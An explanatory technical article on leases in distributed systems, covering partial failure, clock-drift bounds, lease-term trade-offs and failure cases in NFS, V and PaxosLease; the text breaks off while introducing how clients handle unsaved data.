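# Leases in distributed systems and what they guarantee under partial failure

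## Why do distributed programs need locks that expire?

A lease is a right that a server grants for a limited time and that ends unless the holder renews it. It may cover a file, a lock, or the position of leader among a group of servers. In a distributed system, where computers work together by sending messages over a network, one machine can fail while the rest carry on. Leases keep a crashed or unreachable machine from blocking the others forever. File systems, databases and lock services rely on leases, which could in principle also limit how long an AI agent (an AI model that acts through tools, such as file editors) may act on someone's behalf.

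### Two workers and one file

Suppose two programs, worker A and worker B, run on separate machines and can both rewrite the same file in a shared store. To change the file, a worker reads it, edits its own copy and writes the whole copy back. If the file lists 100 orders and both workers read it before either writes, each adds an order and writes back a list of 101. The last write to reach the store erases the other worker's order, leaving 101 orders in the file instead of 102.

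This example adapts one from computer scientist Martin Kleppmann's 2016 critique of Redlock, a locking algorithm for the Redis data store. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort, whose failure can send a user the same email twice, from locks that protect correctness, whose failure can corrupt a file or lose data. The order file needs a lock that protects correctness.

With an ordinary lock, a separate server called the lock service records which worker has the lock. A worker asks for the lock, waits until it is free, reads, edits and writes the file, and then sends a message to release the lock. As long as both workers follow these steps and nothing breaks, no order is lost.

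If A crashes just after taking the lock, it never sends a release message. The record still names A, so B waits forever. On a single computer, the operating system could clean up because it detects when a process ends. The lock service runs on another machine and can't directly detect that A has crashed.

One repair is to take the lock from A after a long enough silence and give it to B. This works if A has crashed, but it can lose data if A is still running. A may only be slow. Many programming languages pause a program now and then to reclaim unused memory (garbage collection), and Kleppmann notes that such pauses have occasionally lasted several minutes. Or A may have lost its connection to the lock service but not to the store. In either case, B takes the lock, reads 100 orders and writes 101. A then writes its own 101 from its old copy, which erases B's order.

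### Partial failure

Both troubles come from partial failure, in which some machines or links fail while the others keep working. *A Note on Distributed Computing* (Waldo, Wyant and colleagues, 1994) treats it as one of the differences between local and distributed programs that no programming interface can hide. Inside one computer, either a failure takes down everything that was working together, or some central component, such as the operating system, can detect it. A network has no such component, and nothing in it can establish which part has failed and inform the rest.

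When the lock service queries A and gets no answer, it can't tell why. A may have crashed, or it may be running very slowly. The network may have lost the query or the reply. Or there may be a partition, a network failure that leaves groups of working machines unable to reach each other.

Sun's Network File System (NFS), which let workstations use files on a distant server as if they were local, posed the same choice as the lock service. Waldo and colleagues at Sun describe its two settings. Under a "hard mount", a program hung until its server responded, so one crashed server could freeze many workstations, including some that seemed unrelated to it. Under a "soft mount", the program got an error instead, and programs not written to expect such errors could easily corrupt their files. Administrators tried to avoid both problems by tuning how long to wait and how often to retry, but failed.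 By 1994 hard mounts were almost universal, because people preferred frozen machines to damaged files.

### What a timeout can establish

Most systems detect crashes with heartbeats, messages that a machine sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) outlines a typical scheme in which every process periodically sends an "is-alive" message to all the others. If a process's messages stop for longer than a set timeout, the others add it to a list of suspects. If a message from it arrives later, they remove it from the list and lengthen the timeout to avoid wrongly suspecting it again.

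When a timeout expires, B can only suspect that A has crashed. No message arrived within a set time on the local clock, but A may still be running and may still send messages to the store. A longer timeout makes false alarms less likely, but it also makes B wait longer after every real crash.

Overwriting someone's work violates a safety property, while waiting forever violates a liveness property. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, defined a safety property as one stating that something will not happen, and a liveness property as one stating that something must happen. For example, it is a safety property that A and B never hold the lock at once, and a liveness property that a worker that asks for the lock eventually gets it.

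Alpern and Schneider made the distinction precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, σ, and a property P as a set of such sequences.

- P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has some finite beginning σᵢ that is already beyond repair: for every continuation β, the run σᵢβ is outside P too.
- P is a liveness property if no finite beginning is ever beyond repair: every finite α has some continuation β that puts αβ in P.

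If A and B ever both hold the lock, they violate safety at a definite instant, and nothing that happens later can undo it. B's wait violates liveness only if it never ends, because the release message could still arrive after an hour or a year. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, which is a good reason to specify both for a lock. A lock service that never grants a lock would satisfy safety alone. An ordinary lock remains safe when A crashes while holding it, but loses liveness. Breaking the lock after a timeout restores liveness but makes safety depend on a guess that A has crashed.

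### How much may a program assume about time?

How well a program can guess whether A has crashed depends on what its designer may assume about machines and networks. Theorists sort these assumptions into models. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer's *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988) defines a synchronous system as one with known upper bounds on the time a message takes (Δ) and on how much faster one processor can run than another (Φ). If no messages are lost either, a query and its answer take at most 2Δ plus the time A needs to respond, so if that time passes without an answer, A has crashed.

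An asynchronous system has no such bounds. Messages and individual steps of a program can take any length of time, and clocks can drift without limit, so no timeout is long enough. In *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, a paper on the lock service Google built for its data centres, Burrows (2006) advises practitioners to beware of protocols that assume much more than this model does, because Ethernet and the Internet can lose, delay and reorder packets. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which packets spent about 90 seconds in the network.

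Dwork and colleagues proposed a middle ground called partial synchrony, in which either the bounds exist but their values are unknown, or the values are known but the bounds hold only after some unknown time. A reasonably reliable data centre comes close to this because its messages and machines are usually prompt but occasionally slow.

The models matter for the lock service itself, which can crash like any other machine. Operators therefore run several copies, called replicas, which have to agree on who has the lock. This is a consensus problem. Each process starts with a proposal, and all processes that decide must choose the same one. In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in an asynchronous system if even one process may stop without warning, although the network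 delivers every message. Their model has no synchronized clocks, so processes can't use timeouts, and it gives them no way to tell a dead process from a slow one. They concluded that solving consensus in practice requires more realistic assumptions about timing or a weaker requirement than a guaranteed decision.

Practical protocols, of which Paxos is the best known, decide by majority. Chubby usually runs five replicas, of which three must be working. Any two groups of three out of five share at least one member, and the protocol uses what that member has already accepted to keep the groups from reaching conflicting decisions. If a partition splits the five into three and two, the three can continue and the two cannot decide anything. Dwork and colleagues showed that surviving t crashed machines under partial synchrony takes at least 2t + 1 machines. In their protocols, late messages or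 a wrong timeout can delay a decision but never cause disagreement. Burrows makes the same point about Paxos, which needs clocks for liveness but not for safety.

Consensus gives the workers a reliable record of who holds the lock, but it doesn't ensure that A learns of a change. If a partition cuts A off from the five replicas, all five can agree to give the lock to B, and A will keep writing to the store because no message to stop can reach it.

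### A right that ends by itself

The solution is to set an expiry time for the right in advance, while messages still get through. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989), which proposed the mechanism for file caches, defines a lease as giving its holder "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". The server that grants the lease is the grantor, and the time it lasts without renewal is the lease term.

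Suppose A holds a lease with a term of ten seconds. While A is healthy, it sends a heartbeat every three seconds or so, and each time the grantor renews the lease for another ten. If A crashes, the renewals stop, and the grantor waits for the last term to end before giving the lease to B. If a partition cuts A off, A's program stops writing when the term ends by A's own clock, without needing a message from anyone. The grantor does not have to find out whether A crashed, stalled or lost its connection, because the lease has expired in all three cases.

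This works only if the two machines measure the ten seconds alike, and it matters which clock they use. A time-of-day clock gives the date and hour, and it can jump. Kleppmann points out that a standard Unix function for reading it may suddenly return a time minutes later or earlier than expected, because an administrator has reset the clock or the software that synchronizes it over the network has corrected a large error. A monotonic clock measures only elapsed time. It never goes backwards, but it counts from an arbitrary starting point, so its reading means nothing on another machine. A lease that ends "at noon" requires the time-of-day clocks of grantor and holder to agree, while one that ends "in ten seconds" requires only that their clocks run at nearly the same rate.

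That weaker condition, a known bound on clock drift (the rate at which a clock gains or loses time), is the minimum that Gray and Cheriton set. If A's clock runs fast, A stops early and has to ask again, which is harmless. If A's clock runs slow, or the grantor's runs fast, B can receive the lease while A is still counting. A must also start its count no later than the grantor does. It can do this by counting from the moment it sent its request, since the grant cannot have come before that, however long the reply took.

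A lease depends on clocks instead of on messages arriving. With an ordinary lock, B gets its turn only if a message from A gets through. Lost messages can still make A lose its lease while it is healthy, or make B wait until the term ends, but they cannot produce two holders. A bad clock can, so the safety of a lease, unlike that of Paxos, depends on an assumption about time.

Gray and Cheriton considered it acceptable for leases to depend on clocks, because clock failures are much rarer than crashes and broken connections. In *How to Build a Highly Available System Using Consensus* (1996), Butler Lampson writes that general consensus is resource-intensive, so practical systems keep it for emergencies and do most of their work under leases, which he calls "locks that time out". Kleppmann is stricter, arguing that timing assumptions that hold most of the time are not good enough where correctness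 depends on a lock.

The order file example supports the stricter view even when both clocks are accurate. A may send its write in the ninth second of the lease, and the network may deliver it in the twelfth, after B has taken over. A cannot recall the write, so the store has to reject it, for instance by checking a fencing token, a number that increases with every lease grant and that the client includes with each request.

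## How did the first leases work, and how long should a lease last?

Gray and Cheriton designed the first leases for copies of files in V, an experimental operating system at Stanford whose workstations kept their files on a shared server. A workstation could keep a copy of a file in its own memory, called a cache, to avoid fetching it over the network again. The copy became stale as soon as another workstation changed the file. Gray and Cheriton wanted the caches to be consistent, meaning that programs would behave as if only one copy of each file existed.

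### A lease on a cached file

Worker A's lease on the order file is exclusive, but a lease in V can have many holders at once, because many workstations can safely read the same file. Until a holder's term ends, the server may not change the file without that holder's approval.

1. A workstation asks the server for a file. The server sends the contents together with a lease.
2. While the lease lasts, the workstation answers every further read from its own copy and sends no messages.
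3. After the lease has expired, the next read makes the workstation ask for an extension. If the file has changed in the meantime, the workstation also gets the new contents.
4. A workstation that changes a file sends the change straight to the server. The server asks the other holders for approval, and each holder discards its copy before approving. The server carries out the write once every holder has approved or let its lease run out.

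Gray and Cheriton use the example of the program file for LaTeX, a typesetting system. When a workstation first runs LaTeX, it receives a ten-second lease on the file. If the user runs LaTeX again five seconds later, the workstation uses its copy without contacting the server. Once the lease expires, the workstation has to check with the server before using its copy again. When someone installs a new version, the server asks the workstations that hold leases on the file for approval, which normally takes milliseconds. If one of them has crashed or lost its connection, the installation waits at most ten seconds for that workstation's lease to expire.

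The server grants no new leases on a file while a write to it is waiting. Otherwise a steady stream of readers could postpone the write forever.

A server that crashes may lose its list of leases while the holders go on relying on them. Gray and Cheriton have the server remember only the longest term it has granted and delay all writes for that long after it restarts. The server could instead record every lease on disk, but they doubted this would be worth the extra disk traffic unless terms were much longer than the time a restart takes.

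Gray (1990), in *Performance and Fault-Tolerance in a Cache for Distributed File Service*, his doctoral thesis, reduces the protocol to two rules:

- The server must not carry out a write while anyone holds an unexpired lease on the item and has not approved the write.
- A cache may answer a read from its copy only if its lease has covered the whole time since it fetched or last checked that copy, and it has approved no write in that time.

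Each side can follow its rule even if no messages get through, the server by waiting and the cache by not using its copy.

The first rule also separates a lease from an ordinary expiry date on cached data, because a lease restricts the grantor as well as the holder. The Domain Name System, which translates Internet names into addresses, attaches a time limit to each answer, and caches keep the answer until the limit passes. If the data changes before then, the caches go on giving out the old version.

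### Checking every time, or never

Earlier file systems had mostly used what Gray and Cheriton describe as leases with either a zero or an infinite term.

With a lease term of zero, a cache checks with the server every time it uses a copy. The prototype of the Andrew file system at Carnegie Mellon University did this whenever a program opened a file. Howard, Kazar and colleagues (1988), in *Scale and Performance in a Distributed File System*, counted the calls to five of its servers over a month. On average, 61.7% of the calls were only checks on whether a cached copy was still valid, while about 6% transferred a file. Performance was usually acceptable up to about 20 active users per server, but the project was planning for thousands of workstations.

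With an infinite term, a cache may use its copy until the server sends a callback, a notice that the data has changed. The revised Andrew system adopted this scheme, which removed most of the checks but brought back the problem of the crashed lock holder. If the server can't reach a workstation that has a copy, it can either hold up the write until the workstation returns, perhaps forever, or go ahead and leave the workstation with stale data. Andrew went ahead with the write. A workstation that had missed a callback would not notice until it next contacted the server, so Andrew made workstations check in every ten minutes to limit how long they might use stale data.

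*Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems* (Yin, Alvisi and colleagues, 1998) compares message traffic and write delays when a client reads an object R times a second. Checking with the server at every read takes one exchange per read and never delays a write. With callbacks, reading a cached copy takes no messages, but a single unreachable client can delay a write indefinitely. With a lease of t seconds, the client renews on about one read in every R·t, and an unreachable client can delay a write by at most t seconds.

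### What a lease costs the server

Gray and Cheriton built a simple mathematical model to find out how long t should be. It describes one server with one file and uses these quantities:

- N is the number of workstations, each with its own cache.
- R and W are the numbers of reads and writes per second by each workstation.
- S is the number of caches that share the file when someone writes to it.
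- m_prop is the time a message spends travelling, and m_proc is the time one machine needs to send or receive it.
- ε is an allowance for disagreement between clocks.
- t_s is the term the server grants, and t_c is the part of it that the cache can use.

The usable term is shorter than the granted one because the lease has to reach the cache, and because the cache must stop a little early in case its clock is behind:

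t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

In V the difference was small. Gray's thesis gives 1 millisecond for travel, 0.25 for processing at each end and 100 for clock uncertainty, which leaves about 9.9 seconds of a ten-second lease. But if t_s is less than about a tenth of a second, t_c is zero and writes have to wait for leases that no reader can use, so a term of zero is better than an extremely short one.

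The server's load from keeping caches consistent, in messages per second, is

2NR / (1 + R·t_c) + NSW

The first part comes from renewals, each of which takes two messages, a request and a reply. A renewal covers the read that triggered it and, on average, another R·t_c reads before the lease expires. The workstations together make NR reads a second, and one in every 1 + R·t_c of them needs a renewal.

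The second part is the message traffic from approvals. The server sends one message to all the holders at once and receives S − 1 replies, since the writer's own request counts as its approval. That makes S messages for each of the NW writes per second. If nobody shares the file (S = 1), the server needs no approvals and this part is zero.

With a zero term the load is simply 2NR, because every read needs a check and no write needs approval. For a shared file, a lease reduces the load if

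2NR > 2NR / (1 + R·t_c) + NSW

Dividing both sides by NSW and rearranging gives a condition in terms of what Gray and Cheriton call the lease benefit factor, α = 2R/(SW). A lease pays if α is greater than 1 and

t_c > 1 / (R(α − 1))

The factor α rises with the ratio of reads to writes and falls with the number of caches that have to approve each write. In the trace (a log of file accesses) that Gray used for his thesis, a workstation made 1.44 reads and 0.0399 writes a second. If ten caches shared every file it wrote, α would be about 7.2, and any lease with more than 0.11 seconds of usable time would be worthwhile. With more than 72 caches, α would fall below 1, and no lease of any length would be worthwhile. The second result is only a rough guide, because Gray warns that his estimates become unreliable before S reaches twenty, when replies start to compete for the network.

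### Why ten seconds was enough

To estimate the model's parameters, Gray and Cheriton recorded one workstation's file accesses while it recompiled V's file server. The workstation made 0.864 reads a second, and with a zero lease term, consistency checks made up 30% of the server's traffic. The table below applies their formula to an unshared file, for a workload that would require the server to handle 100 messages with a zero term. The calculation allows 0.1 seconds for message delays and clock error.

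| Lease term | Consistency messages | All messages | Longest wait for an unreachable holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 100.0 | none |
| 2 seconds | 11.4 | 81.4 | 2 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 5.7 | 75.7 | 5 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 3.1 | 73.1 | 10 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 1.1 | 71.1 | 30 seconds |
| Infinite | 0 | 70.0 | no limit |

A ten-second lease cuts consistency traffic to about 10% of its original level and total traffic by 27%, leaving the total 4.5% higher than with an infinite term. Extending the lease to thirty seconds saves only another 2% of the original total traffic and triples the longest wait, so Gray and Cheriton recommended a term of about ten seconds.

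Leases also save the user time, which matters more on slow networks. Gray considered a network on which a message and its reply take a tenth of a second. In his trace, a workstation did 677 milliseconds of other work for each read or write. A check at every read would add almost 15% to that time, while a ten-second lease would add about 1%.

The evidence behind the recommendation is thin. It comes from one short trace of one workstation. The trace contained no writes to shared files, so every figure for sharing comes from the formula alone. The model also ignores the time messages spend queueing at a busy server, and it assumes that reads arrive at random (as a Poisson process), whereas real programs read files in bursts. Bursts favour leases because more reads fall within one term. When Gray and Cheriton replayed the trace in a simulation, short terms did even better than the formula predicted.

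Gray's thesis added two more traces, a benchmark from the Andrew project and a LaTeX run. In simulation, ten-second leases eliminated between 89% and 95% of the consistency checks across all three traces. The new traces also had no write sharing, and V's file server only partly supported leases when he finished the thesis. The conclusion that a few seconds are enough is well supported for a workstation working mostly on its own files, but it was a prediction for heavily shared files.

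### How to choose a term

As the lease term t grows, renewal traffic falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, while the wait after a failure grows in proportion to t. Each doubling of the term therefore eliminates half as many messages as the previous doubling but adds twice as much waiting. If worker A holds a ten-second lease on the order file and renews it every three seconds, it sends 1,200 heartbeats an hour, and worker B may have to wait ten seconds after a crash. With a one-minute lease and a heartbeat every twenty seconds, A sends 180 an hour, but B may have to wait a minute.

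In *Do leases buy us anything?* (2019), Murat Demirbas describes leases as giving up some availability to get availability back. When a machine becomes unreachable, a storage system must pause until that machine's lease expires, and can then safely continue without it.

Gray concluded from his model that the only lease terms worth considering are zero and the longest that users can tolerate. If a lease reduces traffic at all, a longer one always reduces it further, so the only limit on the term is the wait after a failure. The designer therefore first decides how long a write may stall when a machine disappears.

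The rule ignores what Gray and Cheriton call false sharing. A workstation may still hold a lease on a file it has finished with, and the server must still ask for its approval. Gray's remedy is for a cache to give up its lease when the server asks about a file the cache has not used lately. Without such a remedy, very long leases can increase traffic. In a simulation of web browsing, Yin and colleagues found that the number of messages under plain leases fell until the term reached about 100,000 seconds, or 28 hours, and then rose slightly. By then, the server was more likely to change a page than the client was to read it again.

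The right term also depends on what the holder may do with the lease. V's workstations sent every change to the server immediately. *Not Quite NFS, Soft Cache Consistency for NFS* (Macklem, 1994) describes a variant of NFS for the 4.4BSD operating system in which a client with a write lease could collect its changes and send them later, provided it sent them all before giving up the lease. Macklem found that five to ten seconds was too short for this and that about thirty seconds worked best on a local network, so he made thirty seconds the default and one minute the maximum. The maximum also determined how long a restarted server had to wait before granting new leases, although it could check its disks while it waited.

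### Ways around the trade-off

Several designs reduce the overhead of renewals without making anyone wait longer. The first appeared in Gray and Cheriton's paper. Standard commands and libraries accounted for almost half of all reads in their trace and none of the writes. They proposed that the server cover each major directory of such files with one lease and regularly broadcast an extension to all workstations, so that workstations don't have to request renewals. To update a file, the server leaves the file's directory out of the next broadcast and waits for the lease to expire. It doesn't have to collect approvals from hundreds of machines or keep track of which ones hold the lease.

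Leases are harder to use for web browsing, because minutes often pass before a reader returns to a page. A ten-second lease has expired by then, so it works no better than checking with the server at every read. Yin and colleagues use two leases: a long one on each object and a short one on the whole group of objects on a server, called a volume. A client may use its copy only while both leases are valid, and the server may change an object as soon as either has expired. An unreachable client therefore delays a write only for the shorter of the two terms. One renewal of the short lease covers every object in the volume, so a client that reads several pages from the same site doesn't have to renew it separately for each page.

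They tested this on about a million page reads from 33 workstations at Boston University, adding artificial writes because the trace had none. When a write could wait at most 100 seconds, volume leases needed 30% fewer messages than ordinary leases. The saving rose to 40% when the server also held back change notices for clients whose volume lease had expired and delivered them at the next renewal. The exact saving depends on the artificial writes, but the method should help wherever clients read related objects close together.

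A holder can also renew its lease without sending any extra messages. In IBM's Storage Tank file system, each client has one lease per server, and every ordinary message that the server acknowledges renews it. Burns, Rees and Long (2001), in *An Analytical Study of Opportunistic Lease Renewal*, calculated how many messages this saves for a client that sends ordinary messages at random, an average of ρ per second. If the client had to send separate renewals and the lease term were τ seconds, it would send one renewal for every ρτ ordinary messages. With a term long enough for ten ordinary messages, renewals would add 10% to the traffic.

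If ordinary messages count as renewals, a client needs to send a separate renewal only after a whole term without sending any messages. The probability of this is e^(−ρτ), which falls much faster than 1/(ρτ) as the term grows. For the same term, the extra traffic drops from 10% to about 0.005%. A client that sends a server ten messages a second could use a half-second lease and add less than 1% to its traffic. Earlier systems used terms of ten seconds or more. An idle client gains little because it has no ordinary messages to send, so it must either send separate renewals or let the lease expire.

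### The wait after a restart

None of these designs removes the wait when a server restarts, and file systems in use today still have it. Version 3 of NFS kept no record of its clients, so a restarted server could resume work almost at once. Version 4 introduced leases and locks, and NetApp's *Oracle databases and NFS leases and locks* warns database administrators to expect a pause after a restart while the server determines which client was using what.

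The NFS standard requires this pause, or grace period, to last at least as long as the lease term that was in force before the restart. The old term applies even if an administrator has just shortened it, because clients may still be renewing on the old schedule. The mailing-list post *4.0 client and server restart with decreased lease time* describes a server that was restarted with the term reduced from 90 seconds to 45 and the grace period kept at 90. The client never asked for the new term and kept renewing every 60 seconds, so its lease would have expired before each renewal.

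Short terms also make it more likely that a healthy client will lose its locks during a brief network fault. The Linux NFS server has reduced this risk since version 5.19 with a feature that Oracle's *nfsv4 courteous server* describes. If a client stays out of contact for longer than the lease term, the server keeps its locks valid as long as no other client requests them. The term then determines how soon another client can take over a lock.

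## What does a lease guarantee when machines crash or the network splits?

When an NFS server gives a silent client's lock to another client, it doesn't know whether the silent client has crashed. It relies on the order in which it and the silent client consider the lease expired. *Ditto* (Panas, 2026), a paper on fast reads in replicated databases, requires the grantor to regard the lease as expired only after the holder does. That order must hold in real time, whatever the two clocks show. If it does, and worker A and the grantor both obey their own clocks, A stops using the order file before the grantor can offer it to worker B, so A and B never hold the lease at the same time.

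*FaTLease* (Hupfeld, Kolbeck and colleagues, 2008) describes a protocol for agreeing on leases without a central server. It states the guarantee as an invariant that all valid leases on a resource have the same owner, which allows an owner's renewed lease to overlap its old one.

### How early must the holder stop?

Each side measures the lease on its own clock, so which side sees it expire first depends on how far the clocks can drift. *Nerio* (2011), a protocol for electing a leader, uses the standard definition of a drift bound ρ, under which a clock advances by between (1 − ρ)δ and (1 + ρ)δ seconds during δ seconds of real time.

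Suppose the grantor counts T seconds and A counts H seconds. The largest safe value of H follows in four steps:

1. A sends its request at real time s and starts counting at once.
2. The grantor grants the lease at real time g and starts counting then. It can't answer a request that A has not yet sent, so s ≤ g.
3. If A's clock is as slow as the bound allows, H seconds on it take H/(1 − ρ) real seconds. A therefore stops no later than s + H/(1 − ρ).
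4. If the grantor's clock is as fast as the bound allows, T seconds on it take T/(1 + ρ) real seconds. The grantor therefore treats the lease as expired no earlier than g + T/(1 + ρ).

The lease is safe if A's latest stopping time comes no later than the grantor's earliest expiry. Since s ≤ g, it is enough that H/(1 − ρ) ≤ T/(1 + ρ), or

H ≤ T(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

For a ten-second lease and ρ = 0.001, A must stop after 10 × 0.999/1.001 ≈ 9.98 seconds on its own clock. The margin is only 20 milliseconds, even though a clock with that much drift would gain or lose 86 seconds a day. In the worst case, A's clock runs slow and the grantor's runs fast, and both counts end 9.99 real seconds after they began. If A's clock runs fast and the grantor's runs slow, A stops after 9.97 real seconds and the grantor waits until 10.01, so for 40 milliseconds nobody holds the lease.

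The grantor can apply the safety margin instead of the holder. In *PaxosLease Revisited* (Trencséni, 2026), the holder counts the full term and the grantor waits (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times as long, which is 10.02 seconds here. The inequality is the same, and Trencséni has a machine-checked proof of the arithmetic.

A also loses the time the reply takes to arrive. If the reply arrives 0.2 seconds after the request, A has 9.78 seconds left. If it arrives after A's count has run out, A never held the lease and must ask again.

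The condition can fail even when both clocks are perfect, if the two sides use different values of T. In *4.0 client and server restart with decreased lease time*, an NFS server restarted with a shorter lease while its client still used the old term. The administrators noticed the problem when a process failed and the client logged that it could not reclaim a lock.

None of this requires the two clocks to show the same time. Most of *LeaseGuard* (2025), a lease protocol for replicated databases, can also run on timers with bounded drift.

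FaTLease instead gives each lease an end time, t, so it needs a bound d on the difference between any two clocks. The holder may act until its own clock reads t. Another machine can safely treat the lease as valid until its own clock reads t − d and as ended once that clock has passed t + d, but it has to wait in between.

### Which clock errors do harm?

A clock that breaks the drift bound is dangerous in only one direction, which depends on whether the clock belongs to the grantor or the holder. The table shows the ten-second lease above with one clock off by 10% and the other accurate. It assumes the grantor answers almost instantly, since any delay in the request adds some safety.

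| Faulty clock | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grantor's clock fast | The grantor's count ends after 9.09 s, while A goes on until 9.98 s | Two holders for up to 0.89 s |
| Holder's clock slow | A goes on until 11.09 s, while the grantor's count ends after 10 s | Two holders for up to 1.09 s |
| Grantor's clock slow | The grantor's count ends after 11.11 s | B waits 1.11 s longer |
| Holder's clock fast | A stops after 9.07 s | A loses 0.91 s of use and has to renew more often |

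If both clocks run fast by the same factor, no harm follows, because only the difference between their rates matters.

Sudden clock jumps have the same effect. If the grantor's clock leaps forward by 30 seconds, the grantor immediately treats every ten-second lease as expired. If A's clock jumps back by 30 seconds, A can go on using the file for 30 seconds too long. Trencséni checked two storage systems he had helped to write, Keyspace and ScalienDB, and found that both timed their leases with time-of-day clocks, although their operating systems offered monotonic ones. Keyspace had no protection against jumps in either direction. ScalienDB corrected backward jumps but not forward ones, so its grantors could still end leases too early.

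Gray and Cheriton argued that machines can detect clock faults quickly, either through a protocol that synchronizes the clocks or by putting timestamps in lease messages. The computer scientist Barbara Liskov adds that most systems let an operator set the clock by hand, and no hardware bound covers the error if the operator sets it wrongly.

### Failure by failure

As long as clocks stay within the bound, crashes and lost messages can make a worker wait for a lease but can't cause two workers to hold it at once. The table below assumes a ten-second lease, a worker B that wants it as soon as the failure happens, and machines that follow the rules in the middle column.

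| Failure | Why A and B never hold the lease together | How long B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A crashes | A gives up its old lease if it restarts | The rest of the term, at most 10 s |
| The grantor crashes, then restarts without its records | The grantor grants nothing for a full term after the restart | The outage plus 10 s |
| The network loses A's renewal request | A stops at its old deadline unless a retry succeeds | The rest of the old term |
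| The network loses the grantor's reply | The grantor has extended the lease, and A stops early | The rest of the new term |
| A's renewal request arrives after the lease has expired | The grantor refuses it if B already has the lease | No extra time |
| A partition cuts A off from the grantor | A stops by its own clock | The rest of the term, at most 10 s |
| A partition cuts B off, with A on the grantor's side | A goes on renewing, and B can't obtain a lease | At least until the partition ends |
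| A partition leaves no majority of the grantor's replicas connected | No one can obtain or renew a lease, and A's runs out | Until a majority reconnects |

The lease limits B's wait only if B can reach a working grantor. In the PaxosLease protocol, a majority of machines jointly act as grantor. Trencséni writes that liveness in this protocol requires messages that eventually arrive, reasonably accurate timers, and a majority that stays up for long enough. Even then, two workers that keep overriding each other's proposals can both fail to get the lease, so implementations make them retry after random delays.

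The system has to treat a restarted worker as a new holder. Otherwise it could mistake a delayed message from before the crash for a current one. Trencséni found a sequence in which such a message replaces the record of the worker's live lease with that of a lease it has already released. A delayed release message then clears the record, and another worker obtains the lease before the first worker's lease has expired.

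A grantor that restarts after a crash can wait for old leases to expire instead of recovering its state from disk. Ordinary Paxos makes each replica write to disk at least twice per decision, because its promises must survive a crash. With leases, those promises no longer matter once the lease expires, so a FaTLease replica keeps them in memory and, after a crash, does not participate for one lease term plus the clock allowance d. The other replicas can keep granting leases meanwhile if they still form a majority. Hupfeld and colleagues measured more than 2,500 leases a second on a local network with 20,000 concurrent requests. When they loaded the disk with another program, replicas running ordinary Paxos could not agree on a single lease, while FaTLease slowed only a little.

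The wait must last at least as long as a forgotten lease might still be in use. In Trencséni's model, waiting exactly as long as the holder counts its lease to last was safe when the clocks ran at equal rates, and waiting one unit less produced two holders at once.

It also matters when the holder starts counting, as an error in the original PaxosLease shows. A worker in that protocol first asks whether the lease is free and then, if a majority says yes, asks for the lease itself. The pseudocode published in 2012 started the worker's timer only after the majority had answered. With a lease term and a restart wait of two time units each, the following could happen:

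1. At time 0, A and B both ask, and both grantor machines tell them that the lease is free.
2. Both machines crash, forget their answers, and stay silent until time 2.
3. At time 1, after a delay, A and B process the answers. Each starts a timer that ends at time 3 and asks for the lease.
4. At time 2, the machines start answering again. They accept A's request and then overwrite it with B's, which has a higher number.
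5. Both workers receive their confirmations and hold the lease until time 3.

The failure occurred even though no clock was wrong, no message was lost, and both machines waited the full time. A longer wait wouldn't help, because a worker could process the old answers even later. In the revised protocol, the timer starts when the worker sends its first question, and no machine may replace another worker's live lease. The ban on replacement alone prevents this failure.

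The error had been in print for more than a decade before Trencséni ran a model checker, a program that explores every state a small version of a system can reach. The checks of the revised protocol explored more than five billion distinct states and found none in which two workers held the lease at once. They included at most two workers and three grantor machines, so the claim that the protocol also works for larger groups relies on a written argument.

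Suppose A asks for a renewal three seconds into its lease and the grantor extends the lease to the thirteenth second, but a partition keeps the reply from reaching A. A stops using the file just before the tenth second, but B has to wait until the thirteenth, so nobody may use the file for about three seconds.

A lost reply is harder to handle if the grantor issues leases without being asked, because the holder has no request of its own to time the lease from. *Bodega* (2025), another design for fast reads in replicated databases, handles this by sending a guard message first. The holder accepts the first lease message only if it arrives within a set time after the guard. The grantor can then work out the latest time the holder's lease could end, even if it never receives a reply.

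Renewals can also arrive late even after the network has recovered. The Linux mailing-list post *question about handling off an unresponsive server during lease renewal* cites a warning in the NFS standard about connections that wait longer after each failed attempt to send. After a long partition, the next attempt may be more than a lease term away. If the server has restarted, the client may not notice the restart before the grace period ends.

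After a partition heals, a client that lost its lease still has to re-establish its locks and open files with the server. Oracle describes this work as complex, error-prone, and slow for clients that hold many locks or open files.

### The holder has to obey

Every row of the table assumes that A stops when its count runs out. The grantor cannot make A stop. It only guarantees that it will not give the lease to another holder too early.

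A fault is Byzantine if the faulty machine may do anything, such as send false information, ignore the protocol or give different answers to different machines. Gray and Cheriton guarantee consistency only if certain Byzantine failures, including a broken clock, don't occur. FaTLease and PaxosLease also assume that every machine follows the protocol until it crashes. A worker that ignores its deadline and keeps writing breaks the guarantee, even if the grantor times the lease accurately.

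A worker can use an expired lease without being malicious. Trencséni found a bug in the code of Keyspace and ScalienDB that could cause this. The code read the clock twice, and if the deadline passed between the two readings, the subtraction gave a negative number. The program stored that number in a type that can't hold negative values, which turned it into a very large positive one. A correct program can also use an expired lease if the computer pauses it until after the deadline.

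*T-Lease* (2021) tries to keep the guarantee when an attacker controls the operating system and can tamper with the clock. It runs the lease code in an enclave, an area of memory that the processor shields from the rest of the machine. The operating system can still interrupt the enclave, and the code can't trust the clock to show how long the interruption lasted. An interrupted holder therefore treats its lease as uncertain. An interrupted grantor counts only the time it spent inside the enclave, so it errs towards waiting too long. The design makes the holder's count trustworthy by putting the code that must obey the lease where the attacker can't change it.

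### What to do with unsaved data

Stopping on time is harder if the holder has unfinished work. A workstation in V could stop using its copy of a file because it had already sent every change to the server. Clients of IBM's Storage Tank file system, however, keep changes in memory and write them to disk later. *Safe Caching in a Distributed File System for Network Attached Storage* (Burns, Rees and Long, 2000) describes what such a client must do before its lease ends.

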